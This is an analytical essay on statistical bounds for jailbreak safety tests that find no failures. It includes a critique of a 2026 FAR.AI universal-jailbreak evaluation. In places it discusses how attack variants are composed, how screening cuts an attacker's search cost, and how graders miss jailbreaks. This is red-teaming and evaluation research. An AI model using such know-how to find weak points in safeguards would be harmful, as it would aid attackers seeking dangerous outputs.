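In both sets of data, ρ tends to be lower when the average failure rate is lower. The lowest failure rates in the beta fits, 3% and 5%, both had a ρ of about 0.06. Clustering can still matter as models improve, however. On Llama-3.1-8B, where ρ was 0.08, after one failure, another in the same setting was 3.7 times as likely as average. The ratio was 3.3 for Mistral-7B and 5.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, even though their correlations were several times higher.

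What happens at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 depends on whether the correlation or this ratio stays the same. In a hypothetical set of 30 families of 100 prompts, some families are equally vulnerable and the rest never fail.

| What stays the same | Other failures expected in a family when one prompt fails | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.08 | 8.0 | 69% |
| A ratio of 4 | 0.4 | 8% |
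| Neither, because prompts are independent | 0.1 | 5% |

The rule of three is only slightly wrong if the ratio stays the same, but if the correlation stays the same instead, observing no harmful outputs provides little information about the population of families.

Some evidence comes from lower rates, though only for clustering by request. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on three models. The models failed on 4.69%, 1.77% and 0.22% of attempts, and these failures came from 67, 22 and 15 requests. Independent attempts would have produced failures on about 99, 83 and 20 requests. If the failure rates follow a gamma distribution, these counts imply that one failure made another on the same request about 3, 14 and 5 times as likely as average. The ratio shows no clear trend, which suggests that clustering by request doesn't disappear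 at low rates, but that ρ may become very small. Three models are too few to settle the question, and the interval for the lowest count runs from 5 to 17 requests.

For attacks and templates, the lowest average in these grids is 2.7%. It is still unknown whether one rare failure usually comes with many others in the same template, and this case matters most when a test finds no harmful outputs.

### Larger commercial models

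The Claude 2 model card is an early example from a large commercial model. Testers flagged four of 328 prompts, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that would be flagged. The model answered each prompt five times. About half the answers to one flagged prompt had the problem, as did at least one answer to each of the other three, so between 5 and 18 of the 1,640 answers were failures, or 0.3% to 1.1%. Even if there were 18 failures, scattering them at random would give an average of only about 0.4 prompts per test with two or more. The one prompt known to have several failures therefore hints at clustering, but a single prompt is very little evidence.

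Newer models have much better safeguards, and public data on how their failures cluster are scarce. Feng and colleagues and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal both left out the most advanced commercial models because of the cost. Developers could supply the missing data from their own tests, but Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found that none reported the dependence between outcomes. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes ρ, or at least an upper bound on it.

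### Standard errors for clustered questions

Evaluations of ordinary abilities, such as reading and mathematics, have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a question with score s_i in cluster c, and an average score s̄ over n questions, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

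where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If the questions in a cluster tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller compared the two standard errors on three evaluations, using results from Anthropic's models. The square of their ratio is the design effect, which can be combined with the number of questions per cluster to approximate ρ.

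| Evaluation | What questions in a cluster share | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, translated into several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM is most like a safety test that puts the same request into several templates. These correlations resemble those from the jailbreak studies, but they come from evaluations where both right and wrong answers are common.

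The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes the method easier to use by calculating clustered standard errors for language model evaluations, including those with several answers per question. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) audited the products that AI assistants recommend. They resampled whole prompts instead, and got "appreciably wider" intervals than when they treated each observation as independent.

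Neither method works when no prompt fails. Every score then equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero. Resampling whole families doesn't help, because every resampled test also has no failures. The tester has to take the correlation from other data or assume a value.

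## What bound can be stated when failures cluster?

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 prompts from 30 templates can defend upper bounds on the failure rate from 0.10% to 9.5%, depending on what they assume about clustering, and they can't use the test results to choose the assumption.

### Why a clean test can't supply the correlation

Most corrections for clustering estimate the intra-cluster correlation ρ, or something equivalent, from the data. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, write the effective sample size as

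n_eff = p̂(1 − p̂) / Var(p̂),

where p̂ is the observed share of failures and Var(p̂) is its variance, estimated in a way that allows for clustering. In a clean test both the numerator and the denominator are zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

When no failures are observed, clustered standard errors and resampling (the bootstrap) both give the useless interval [0, 0]. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals based on the normal curve also shrink to zero width, and call this "clearly not right". Generalised estimating equations (GEE) are a regression method that corrects its standard errors using the leftover variation within clusters, but with no failures there is no variation to use.

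Fitting a full statistical model doesn't help estimate ρ either. When no failures are observed, the best-fitting failure rate is always zero, because a rate of zero makes that result certain. At that rate, every value of ρ fits equally well.

### Five bounds from one clean result

The tester therefore has to add an outside assumption. Each assumption gives a formula for P₀, the chance that one family has no failures. With F independent families, the chance of seeing no failures is P₀^F, and the upper bound is the failure rate at which this equals 5%. For 30 families, P₀ must equal 0.05^(1/30), or 0.905. So under any assumption, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a family of 100 prompts has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure.

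If prompts are independent, P₀ = (1 − p)^100, and the bound is the familiar 0.10%.

The beta-binomial model gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and correlation ρ. For a family of c prompts, the chance of no failures is a product with one factor per prompt:

P₀ = ∏ [1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 + (j − 1)ρ)], for j = 0, 1, …, c − 1.

Here j is the number of prompts in the family that have already passed, and each factor is the chance that the next one passes too. The first factor is 1 − p. Each pass makes it more likely that the family is a resistant one, so the chance of a failure keeps falling. With ρ = 0.1, the hundredth prompt in a family whose first 99 have passed is only a twelfth as likely to fail as the first prompt was. Solving P₀^30 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.44%. (The negative binomial formula gives nearly the same figure, 0.46%, if k is set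 to match.)

A different model uses the earlier split into safe and vulnerable families, in which a share v of families fails at rate q and the rest never fail, so p = vq. After one failure, the next prompt in the same family fails with probability q, which must equal the earlier expression p + ρ(1 − p), so

q = p + ρ(1 − p) and P₀ = 1 − v + v(1 − q)^c.

With ρ = 0.1, P₀ reaches 0.905 when 9.5% of families are vulnerable and prompts in them fail 10.9% of the time. The bound on the overall failure rate is the product of these two percentages, 1.04%.

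The design effect gives a quicker answer. For families of 100 prompts with ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the effective sample size is 3,000/10.9, or about 275. For 275 independent prompts, the exact formula gives a bound of 1.08% and the rule of three gives 1.09%.

The last bound makes no assumption about behaviour within families. If a family fails at rate θ and its prompts are independent once θ is fixed, the chance that all c prompts pass is (1 − θ)^c, which is never more than 1 − θ. Averaging over families gives P₀ ≤ 1 − p, and therefore

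P(K = 0) ≤ (1 − p)^F, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/F).

This is the exact bound for F independent prompts, with families in place of prompts. The two sides are equal when θ is always 0 or 1, so the worst case is when each family fails completely or not at all. For 30 families, the bound is 9.5%.

An even simpler proof works without any independence between prompts in a family. A family can only be clean if its first prompt passes, which happens with probability 1 − p. The same argument covers a test that puts the same 100 requests into all 30 templates, which makes the templates dependent on one another. The tester picks 30 of the 3,000 prompts, no two sharing a template or a request. If the tester drew the templates and requests at random, these 30 outcomes are independent, and a clean test requires all of them to pass. The argument also covers a grader that misses harmful outputs in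 whole families. If the grader catches 75% of harmful outputs overall, the bound on the harmful rate is 9.5%/0.75, or 12.7%.

| Assumption about failures within a family | Upper bound | Independent prompts that would give the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts are independent | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 0.44% | 687 |
| Safe or vulnerable families, ρ = 0.1 | 1.04% | 287 |
| Design effect, ρ = 0.1 | 1.08% | 275 |
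| None | 9.5% | 30 |

### Why ρ alone doesn't fix the bound

Three of these rows use the same correlation, yet the largest bound is about two and a half times the smallest. The full range of possible bounds at this correlation is wider. If about 1 template in 9,000 always fails and all the others fail 0.1% of the time, ρ is also 0.1, but the upper bound is only 0.11%, barely above the figure for independent prompts.

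A few families with very high rates can account for nearly all of the variation that ρ measures, but the chance of a clean result depends mainly on how many families have rates close to zero. In the example with 1 template in 9,000, almost no test will include the template that always fails, but every other template has a reasonable chance of revealing a failure in 100 prompts. If instead every family is either safe or vulnerable, most templates reveal no failures however many prompts the tester sends.

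Safe and vulnerable families turn out to be the worst case for a given ρ. To see why, let f(θ) = (1 − θ)^c be the chance that a family with failure rate θ passes, and let Q(θ) be the quadratic curve that equals f at θ = 0 and touches it at θ = q. The standard formula for the error of such a curve is

f(θ) − Q(θ) = f‴(ξ) × θ(θ − q)²/6,

for some ξ between 0 and 1. The third derivative of f is never positive, so f never rises above Q. The average of Q depends only on the mean and variance of θ, which p and ρ determine. The average of f is therefore highest when every family has a rate of exactly 0 or q, where the two curves meet.

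If a tester knows that ρ is 0.1, and that prompts within a family are independent once the family's failure rate is fixed, 1.04% is a valid upper bound whatever the distribution of failure rates across families. It is also valid if ρ is lower, because the worst-case chance of a clean result rises with ρ. The beta-binomial figure of 0.44% is not guaranteed to hold for other distributions. If each family is either safe or vulnerable, a model with a 0.44% failure rate has a 28% chance of a clean result, so the reported "95%" bound would have only 72% confidence.

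The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations, still with 30 families of 100 prompts.

| ρ | Beta-binomial | Safe or vulnerable | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.14% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 0.44% | 1.04% | 1.08% |
| 0.4 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The correlations measured on the grid of 36 attack settings ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. This covers most of the range between correlations that make the rule of three slightly wrong and those that make the test nearly uninformative.

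### Can an effective sample size go into an exact interval?

Survey statisticians have used effective sample sizes in binomial formulas for decades. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Graubard and Korn (1998) proposed a modified binomial interval for rare outcomes in health surveys, with HIV infection and cocaine use as examples. In simulations they describe as limited, their intervals covered the true rate better than intervals based on a normal or Poisson approximation.

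SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes how this widely used statistics package applies the method. The program divides n by the design effect, then multiplies the result by (t₁/t₂)², where t₁ and t₂ are cut-offs from Student's t distribution for the number of prompts and the number of clusters respectively. The second step corrects for the unreliable variance estimate that a small number of clusters gives. For 30 families and a one-sided 95% bound, it reduces the effective sample size from 275 to about 258 and raises the upper bound from 1.08% to 1.15%. A tester who observed no failures would have to do this calculation by hand, since the program estimates the design effect from the data.

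Kaur advises against calculating a Clopper–Pearson bound from an effective sample size (n_eff), for two reasons. The exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. The design effect is also only an approximation for the variance, so using it to calculate the probability of a particular count is a "first-order heuristic". Kaur's reporting template instead asks for the exact Clopper–Pearson bound on the actual number of prompts and a second bound that adjusts for clustering using "Beta-binomial or GEE; not Clopper-Pearson on n_eff".

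The first objection doesn't seem serious. The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) works for any positive n, and Franco and colleagues explicitly allow fractional sample sizes. The second objection is correct, since two sets of families with the same variance can have very different chances of a clean result, but it doesn't favour the beta-binomial. In the running example, Kaur's two figures would be 0.10% and 0.44%, while the worst case for the same ρ is 1.04%. A reader might reasonably take 0.44% as the cautious choice, but the supposedly cruder method gets much closer to the worst case.

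The safe-or-vulnerable and design-effect bounds nearly agree when cρ is large. A vulnerable family will then almost certainly produce at least one failure, so the safe-or-vulnerable bound is roughly 3ρ/F. The design-effect bound, 3(1 + (c − 1)ρ)/(Fc), also approaches 3ρ/F as c grows. Both are about 1% for ρ = 0.1 and 30 families. For ρ above about 0.2, however, the design-effect bound falls very slightly below the worst case, so a tester who wants a guarantee should use the safe-or-vulnerable formula.

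GEE, Kaur's other suggestion, can't produce a bound from a clean test for the reasons given above. Simulations of survey intervals are little help here either. Franco and colleagues compared eight kinds of interval for clustered surveys and found that all of them covered the true rate too rarely when they used a simple estimate of the design effect. They attribute most of the shortfall to uncertainty about the effective sample size, and they got better coverage by assuming that ρ is the same in every part of the population. But they excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which would include every clean one.

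Kaur's template also has fields for the unit that counts as one trial, the number of answers per prompt and the effective sample size. It accepts either an estimate of ρ or an upper bound on it, but after a test with no failures, the tester can only give an upper bound. The tester could usefully add the number of families, F, so that readers can calculate the bound 1 − 0.05^(1/F) without trusting the tester's choice of ρ.

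### Borrowing ρ from another model

The most obvious source for ρ is a test that did produce failures, such as a test of the developer's earlier model or of a version with fewer safeguards. This assumes that failures cluster in the new model as they did in the one that failed.

On some benchmarks, borrowing the correlation from another model looks safe. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on questions about industrial maintenance, with an average of about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91 for every model, but those questions were close variants of one another, and wrong answers were common. In the jailbreak study by Maple and colleagues, the correlation was about five times as high for one model as for another on the same attack settings. Feng and colleagues caution that the beta distributions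 they fitted to jailbreak data describe one set of requests, tested in one way, and are not "universal constants".

The deeper problem is that a model can improve in two ways, which affect ρ differently. If the developer blocks templates one at a time, the remaining vulnerable templates fail as often as before. The chance of a second failure in a family after a first one then stays the same, and so, roughly, does ρ. If the developer instead makes the model more resistant to every family, all the families' failure rates fall by the same proportion. That chance then falls in proportion to the average failure rate, and ρ shrinks along with it.

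For Llama-3.1-8B, ρ was 0.08 and the ratio was 3.7. For a clean test of 30 families of 100 prompts, borrowing the correlation gives a worst-case bound of 0.83%, while borrowing the ratio gives 0.12%. To choose between these bounds, which come from the same data, the tester has to decide which kind of improvement the new model has had. A developer will usually know something about this, but an outside tester may not.

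The source test also needs enough families. Feng and colleagues simulated fitting a beta distribution to 159 requests and found that 50 attempts per request gave nearly as precise an estimate as 1,000. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of requests, so a source test with only three templates gives a poor estimate to borrow, however many prompts it contains.

A tester can allow for uncertainty in ρ the same way they allow for an uncertain grader, by splitting the 5% chance of error equally between an upper limit for ρ and the clean result. If the estimate of ρ is 0.1 and its upper limit is 0.2, the worst-case bound rises from 1.04% to 2.6%.

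### Graded scores and more common outcomes

Some graders score each answer instead of marking it yes or no. These scores vary even when none reaches the threshold for a failure, so the tester can measure their correlation within families from the clean test. However, this correlation is not the same as the correlation between failures.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3 within families, and an answer counts as a failure when its score passes a threshold that only 1 in 1,000 answers reaches. The correlation between failures is then about 0.014. For the running example, this model gives an upper bound of about 0.15%, whereas putting 0.3 directly into the safe-or-vulnerable formula gives 3.1%. The lower bound depends on the scores staying normal far into the tail, where the tester has no data. A template that either does nothing or switches off the model's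 refusals entirely might not show up in the ordinary scores.

The correlation can also be borrowed from a more common outcome. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four AI models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, and collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. About a quarter of the answers named an individual. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

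Żatuchin also checked the answers against a list of 939 professionals. For Dutch car dealers, ten prompts and 200 answers produced no match. If the 200 answers were independent, the upper bound on the match rate would be 1.5%. With the borrowed correlation of 0.258, the effective sample size is 34 and the bound is 8.5%. This assumes that matches to the list cluster as strongly as names in general, which nobody could check from a count of zero. The count was zero partly because the matching program couldn't recognise names that began with an accented capital. Fixing this error raised the match rate to 1%.

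### Positive controls, similarity and priors

The tester could also estimate ρ from the failures of a positive control, the model with a known harmful capability that Kaur recommends testing. This assumes that the control's failures cluster for the same reasons as the target's. A control with no safeguards may comply with nearly every request in every template. The templates would then hardly differ, and the estimate of ρ would be close to zero, even though the target might be vulnerable to just one template. A control with moderately weak safeguards would probably be more informative.

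Another approach measures how alike the prompts are, without looking at outcomes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into components and scores the similarity of two jailbreaks as the share of components they have in common, leaving out any that appear in all of them. It then calculates

N_eff = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw),

where w lists the weight of each jailbreak and R is the table of similarities. The leaderboard gives unsuccessful jailbreaks a weight of zero, so with no successes this formula too becomes 0/0. A tester could give every prompt the same weight instead. For 30 families of 100 prompts with similarity r inside each family and none between families, the result is 3,000/(1 + 99r), the design-effect formula with similarity in place of correlation. Prompts that share a template would presumably have r close to 1, which takes the tester back to 30 effective prompts and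 a bound of 9.5%. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar outcomes, so this is more a way to identify families than to measure ρ.

A tester can also put a prior on ρ. Bowyer and colleagues do this with a beta-binomial model in which ρ = 1/(d + 1) and d has an exponential prior with mean 1. In their simulations with clustered questions, only this method's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. However, the simulated data came from the prior the method assumes, which gives it an advantage.

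When a test finds no failures, the bound depends mostly on the prior. The prior used by Bowyer and colleagues has a median ρ of 0.59 and leads to a 95% Bayesian bound of about 5% for the running example. Fixing ρ at 0.1, with everything else unchanged, gives 0.44%. An exponential prior may suit the reading-comprehension questions they had in mind, but there is no particular reason to think it describes jailbreak templates.

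### More families with fewer prompts in each

Every method of choosing ρ after the test is open to dispute, so it is better to design the test in a way that makes ρ matter less. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough? (2026)*, a study of how many human ratings it takes to compare two models, shows why extra prompts in the same family are a poor investment. To get the information of n₀ independent observations from a single cluster takes

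n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ)

observations, which becomes infinite as n₀ approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, one family can never be worth more than ten independent prompts. It takes 81 prompts to reach the equivalent of nine, and 891 to reach 9.9. Thirty families can therefore never be worth more than 300 prompts, and the design-effect bound can't fall below about 1% however many prompts the tester sends.

Spreading the same 3,000 prompts over more families tightens the bound under every assumption. The table uses ρ = 0.1 for the two middle columns of bounds and assumes that no harmful output was observed in any case.

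| Families | Prompts per family | Beta-binomial | Safe or vulnerable | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.93% | 3.4% | 26% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.44% | 1.04% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.22% | 0.32% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.14% | 0.15% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

With 300 families, the beta-binomial and the worst case give nearly the same bound, so the tester no longer has to justify a particular distribution but still needs a value for ρ. With one prompt per family, the tester doesn't need ρ either, and the rule of three applies without adjustment.

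New families cost more than new prompts, because someone has to find or write each template. Suppose a new template costs a times as much as sending one prompt. For a fixed budget, the effective sample size is largest when the number of prompts per family is

c = √(a(1 − ρ)/ρ).

If a is 100 and ρ is 0.1, this gives 30 prompts per family. The running example, with 30 templates and 3,000 prompts, costs as much as 6,000 prompts. The same money would buy 46 templates with 30 prompts each. That is less than half as many prompts in total, but a clean result would lower the design-effect bound from 1.08% to 0.84% and the no-assumption bound from 9.5% to 6.3%.

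A tester who doesn't trust any value of ρ should use one prompt per template, since only the number of families affects the no-assumption bound. The budget would then cover 59 templates and give a bound of 5.0%, but the tester would give up the chance of a much lower bound if ρ is small.

This depends on the new families being separate draws from the population the tester cares about. A language model can quickly turn 30 templates into 3,000, but if the new ones are rewordings that succeed or fail together with their originals, the test still has only 30 families.

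## What did a 2026 jailbreak test conclude from finding none?

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, published a test of 1,500 attacks built from only 23 basic strategies. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on most harmful requests in a field, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI applied the rule of three to this result and concluded that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one.

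### Fifteen hundred variants and three screens

*AI Security Leaderboard* calls each attack a variant, which combines one core strategy that carries the harmful request with optional additions. From more than 100 million valid combinations, FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer composed the other 500 by hand, with the same even spread.

The test used 72 harmful requests from each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI dropped weak variants early, separately for each model and domain.

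| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed the third stage counted as universal in that domain. The grader, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer had to pass on all three.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain, from either set of variants, for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though random search found none for either model in biology.

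### No universal jailbreaks, but some failures

FAR.AI counted jailbreak variants instead of harmful outputs, so this is not a clean result in the sense used so far. A variant that succeeded on half the requests in a domain would produce dozens of harmful outputs but would not count as universal. Even without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one of the 360 requests in at least one of ten attempts.

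Fable 5 gave no harmful output in 3,600 jailbreak attempts. Treating the attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.08% on the failure rate. But Anthropic's systems blocked all of these requests before the model could answer, and a single gap in that filter could affect many requests at once.

The rule of three still applies to the main result if each variant counts as one trial. With no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random variants, the upper bound on the share of variants that are universal is 0.3%. Because none of the 1,000 was universal in any domain, the same bound covers all five domains at once for these two models.

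### How 0.3% became $14,200

*AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in one domain by multiplying four factors:

expected cost = price per prompt × prompts per variant × variants per universal jailbreak × redundancy factor.

If 10 of 1,000 variants were universal, the third factor would be about 100. With none it would be infinite, so FAR.AI replaces the count with −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, the largest expected count that can't be ruled out at the 5% level after finding none. Dividing 1,000 by the unrounded value gives a third factor of about 334 variants.

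The second factor depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker who fully tests every variant sends 103 prompts per variant, the number FAR.AI calculated was necessary to confirm that a variant is universal. An attacker who screens first sends 8, and sends the other 95 only if the variant looks promising. If almost no variants look promising, screening should therefore cut the number of prompts to about a thirteenth.

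The published figures don't show this. In the domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, screening made the search roughly five to eleven times cheaper. Where it found none, the figure is $14,200 for all four models, with or without screening, even though the models' prices differ. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on random search. That search took at least 40,000 prompts, so each prompt cost at most about 9 cents. At that price, the formula gives about $240 for Grok 4.5 in biology with screening, compared with the published $14,200.

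FAR.AI may have used one ceiling for every model, based on the most expensive model without screening, but it doesn't say so in the report. If $14,200 is what Fable 5 would cost without screening, the figure with screening is about $1,100. That is five to eleven times the formula's estimates for Grok 4.5, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a gap of more than a hundredfold. The true gap could be that large or larger, since $1,100 would be only a lower bound. The count of 334 variants doesn't depend on these prices, so it summarizes the test more reliably than the dollar figure.

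### The correction for near-duplicates

The fourth factor is meant to account for universal jailbreaks that are minor variations of one another. FAR.AI calculates an effective sample size that ignores the overlap between variants, then divides it by the similarity-based one described earlier. The result is 1 if the successful variants have nothing in common, and rises as they become more alike.

If no variant succeeds on more than half the requests, every weight is zero, so the redundancy factor and the similarity-based sample size both become 0/0, which is undefined. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a replacement for the count of universal jailbreaks when there are none, but not for the redundancy factor.

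The omission probably doesn't make the $14,200 too high. The factor can't be below 1, so leaving it out gives the lowest cost the formula allows. But if variants built on the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the share of universal variants may need to be higher, which would lower the minimum cost, whereas FAR.AI's correction can only raise it.

Even when there are successes, the correction may not suit FAR.AI's imagined attacker, who tries variants in random order. If 1 in 100 variants works, that attacker needs 100 attempts on average, whether the working variants are near-copies of each other or completely different. The correction makes more sense for an attacker who avoids variants that resemble earlier failures.

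### A fixed list of strategies or a sample of them

If the 23 strategies are the whole population of interest, the 0.3% bound needs no correction for clustering. FAR.AI drew about 43 random variants independently from each strategy. With a fixed set of strategies and a given average failure rate, differences between the strategies' rates can only make finding no failures less likely. The bound applies to the average failure rate with every strategy weighted equally. A uniform draw from the 100 million combinations would give more weight to strategies with more valid combinations.

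Even within this space, a share of 0.3% could amount to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks if every strategy had the same number of combinations.

Attackers aren't limited to these 23 strategies, however. FAR.AI adapted most of its components from papers, code repositories and online forums, and describes them as a representative set that isn't exhaustive. If the 23 strategies were a random sample from a larger population, the test would have 23 families. The bound that makes no assumption about clustering is then

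1 − 0.05^(1/23) = 12.2%.

At that rate, an attacker who drew new strategies from the same population would need about eight variants on average, instead of 334. This is the worst case, in which a strategy's variants either all succeed or all fail. With a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same strategy, the safe-or-vulnerable formula gives a bound of about 1.4%, or 72 variants on average. None of these figures strictly applies to strategies in general, because FAR.AI chose the 23 for being promising and accessible rather than at random.

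### Expected spending and actual spending

FAR.AI defines its dollar figure as the expected cost, which is an average over many searches. But it writes that it is 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k", and the launch statement says that an attacker "would likely need to spend more than $14,000". These claims about what one attacker will spend don't follow from a bound on the average.

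Suppose exactly 0.3% of variants are universal. Attackers would then need to test 334 variants on average to find one, but many would succeed well before that. Half would find a universal jailbreak within 231 variants, for about $9,800 if we accept FAR.AI's price of $42.50 per variant. One in twenty would succeed within 17 variants, for about $730.

A 95% statement about actual spending is possible, but it needs a lower figure. Suppose the tester tries 1,000 random variants, finds no universal jailbreak, and predicts that an attacker's next m random variants won't include one either. If x is the expected number of universal jailbreaks per 1,000 variants, the chance that the test finds none and the prediction then fails is

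e^(−x) × (1 − e^(−mx/1000)).

For m = 145, this chance is at most 5% whatever x is. The tester can therefore predict, with the same kind of guarantee as the upper bound, that the attacker will need more than 145 variants. At FAR.AI's price, 145 variants cost about $6,200.

### What the grader missed

Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grader by labelling 600 answers by hand. The grader missed 23.6% of the answers that the team judged to be successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others.

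Missing a quarter of the harmful answers matters more here than in a simple count, because the grader has to flag 75% of a variant's answers for it to pass the third stage. If a variant succeeded on all 72 requests, the grader would flag about 55 on average, barely more than the 54 needed. Assuming the misses are independent, it would pass about two thirds of the time. A variant that succeeded on 65 requests would pass about 14% of the time, and one that succeeded on 54 would almost never pass. In biology, even a variant that always succeeded would pass only about 8% of the time.

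The earlier formula for an imperfect grader divides the bound by the detection probability, which here is the chance that FAR.AI recognises a universal jailbreak. For variants that always succeed, dividing by this probability raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.45%, or to 3.6% in biology. For variants that barely meet FAR.AI's definition of universal, the third stage provides almost no evidence.

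The first stage is much less sensitive to missed answers because it requires only four successes out of eight. A variant that truly succeeded on 75% of requests would pass it about 79% of the time. If no variant passed this stage on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the bound would be about 0.38%, even for variants that only just qualify as universal. FAR.AI reports the final counts but not how many variants passed each stage, although that number would be easy to add. Within each domain, every variant also faced the same eight requests, so if those were unusually hard, the first stage could have eliminated many effective variants at once.

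The 23.6% figure may not apply to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes a validation sample of 200 answers from these two models and 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the confirmed jailbreaks were among the 400. The grader had flagged roughly half of those 400 answers, and 28% of the ones it hadn't flagged were in fact jailbreaks. If it had flagged only a fifth of them, with the same error rates among flagged and unflagged answers, it would have caught only 46% of the jailbreaks.

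For the two more robust models, the labellers first judged five GPT-5.5 answers to be jailbreaks, none of which the grader had flagged. A second, blind review reversed all five labels, leaving no confirmed jailbreaks among the 200 answers. That is reassuring about how common harmful answers were, but without confirmed jailbreaks, nobody could measure how many the grader misses on models like these. The sample didn't include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The second review covered only answers on which the grader and the labeller disagreed, so it could lower the measured error rates but not reveal mistakes that both had made.

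FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some jailbreaks, but argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That seems reasonable for a ranking with hundreds of universal jailbreaks on one side and none on the other. But a bound on the failure rate has to allow for any jailbreaks the grader missed.

### Random and expert attackers

The share of universal variants depends heavily on who composes them.

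| Model | Random variants | Expert variants | Expert rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Unknown |

Both sets use the same components and spread them evenly over the same 23 strategies, but the expert chose additions that tend to work. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, someone composing variants this way would need about two attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak, while a random search would need 56. An upper bound of 0.3% for random variants therefore doesn't apply to the variants a skilled attacker would compose.

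The expert's 500 failed attempts against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are arguably better evidence of robustness than the 1,000 random ones, but the $14,200 figure is calculated without them. If they were a random sample of what this expert might write, the upper bound on the expert's success rate would be 0.6%. If the expert were also 12 to 26 times as effective as random search against these models, the bound on the random rate would fall to between 0.02% and 0.05%. Both assumptions are doubtful, because one person wrote all 500 variants and the advantage measured on two weakly defended models may not carry over to strongly defended ones.

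The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers. According to the show notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Such an expert draws attacks from a very different distribution than the test did, one in which universal jailbreaks are evidently less rare.

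Public competitions provide another distribution of attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a November 2026 contest in which people tried to break 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On Gray Swan's own tests, which use attacks from such contests, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of breaking per attempt on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's result because they concern different models and count individual breaks, while a universal jailbreak has to work on three quarters of a domain's requests.

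### After the July test

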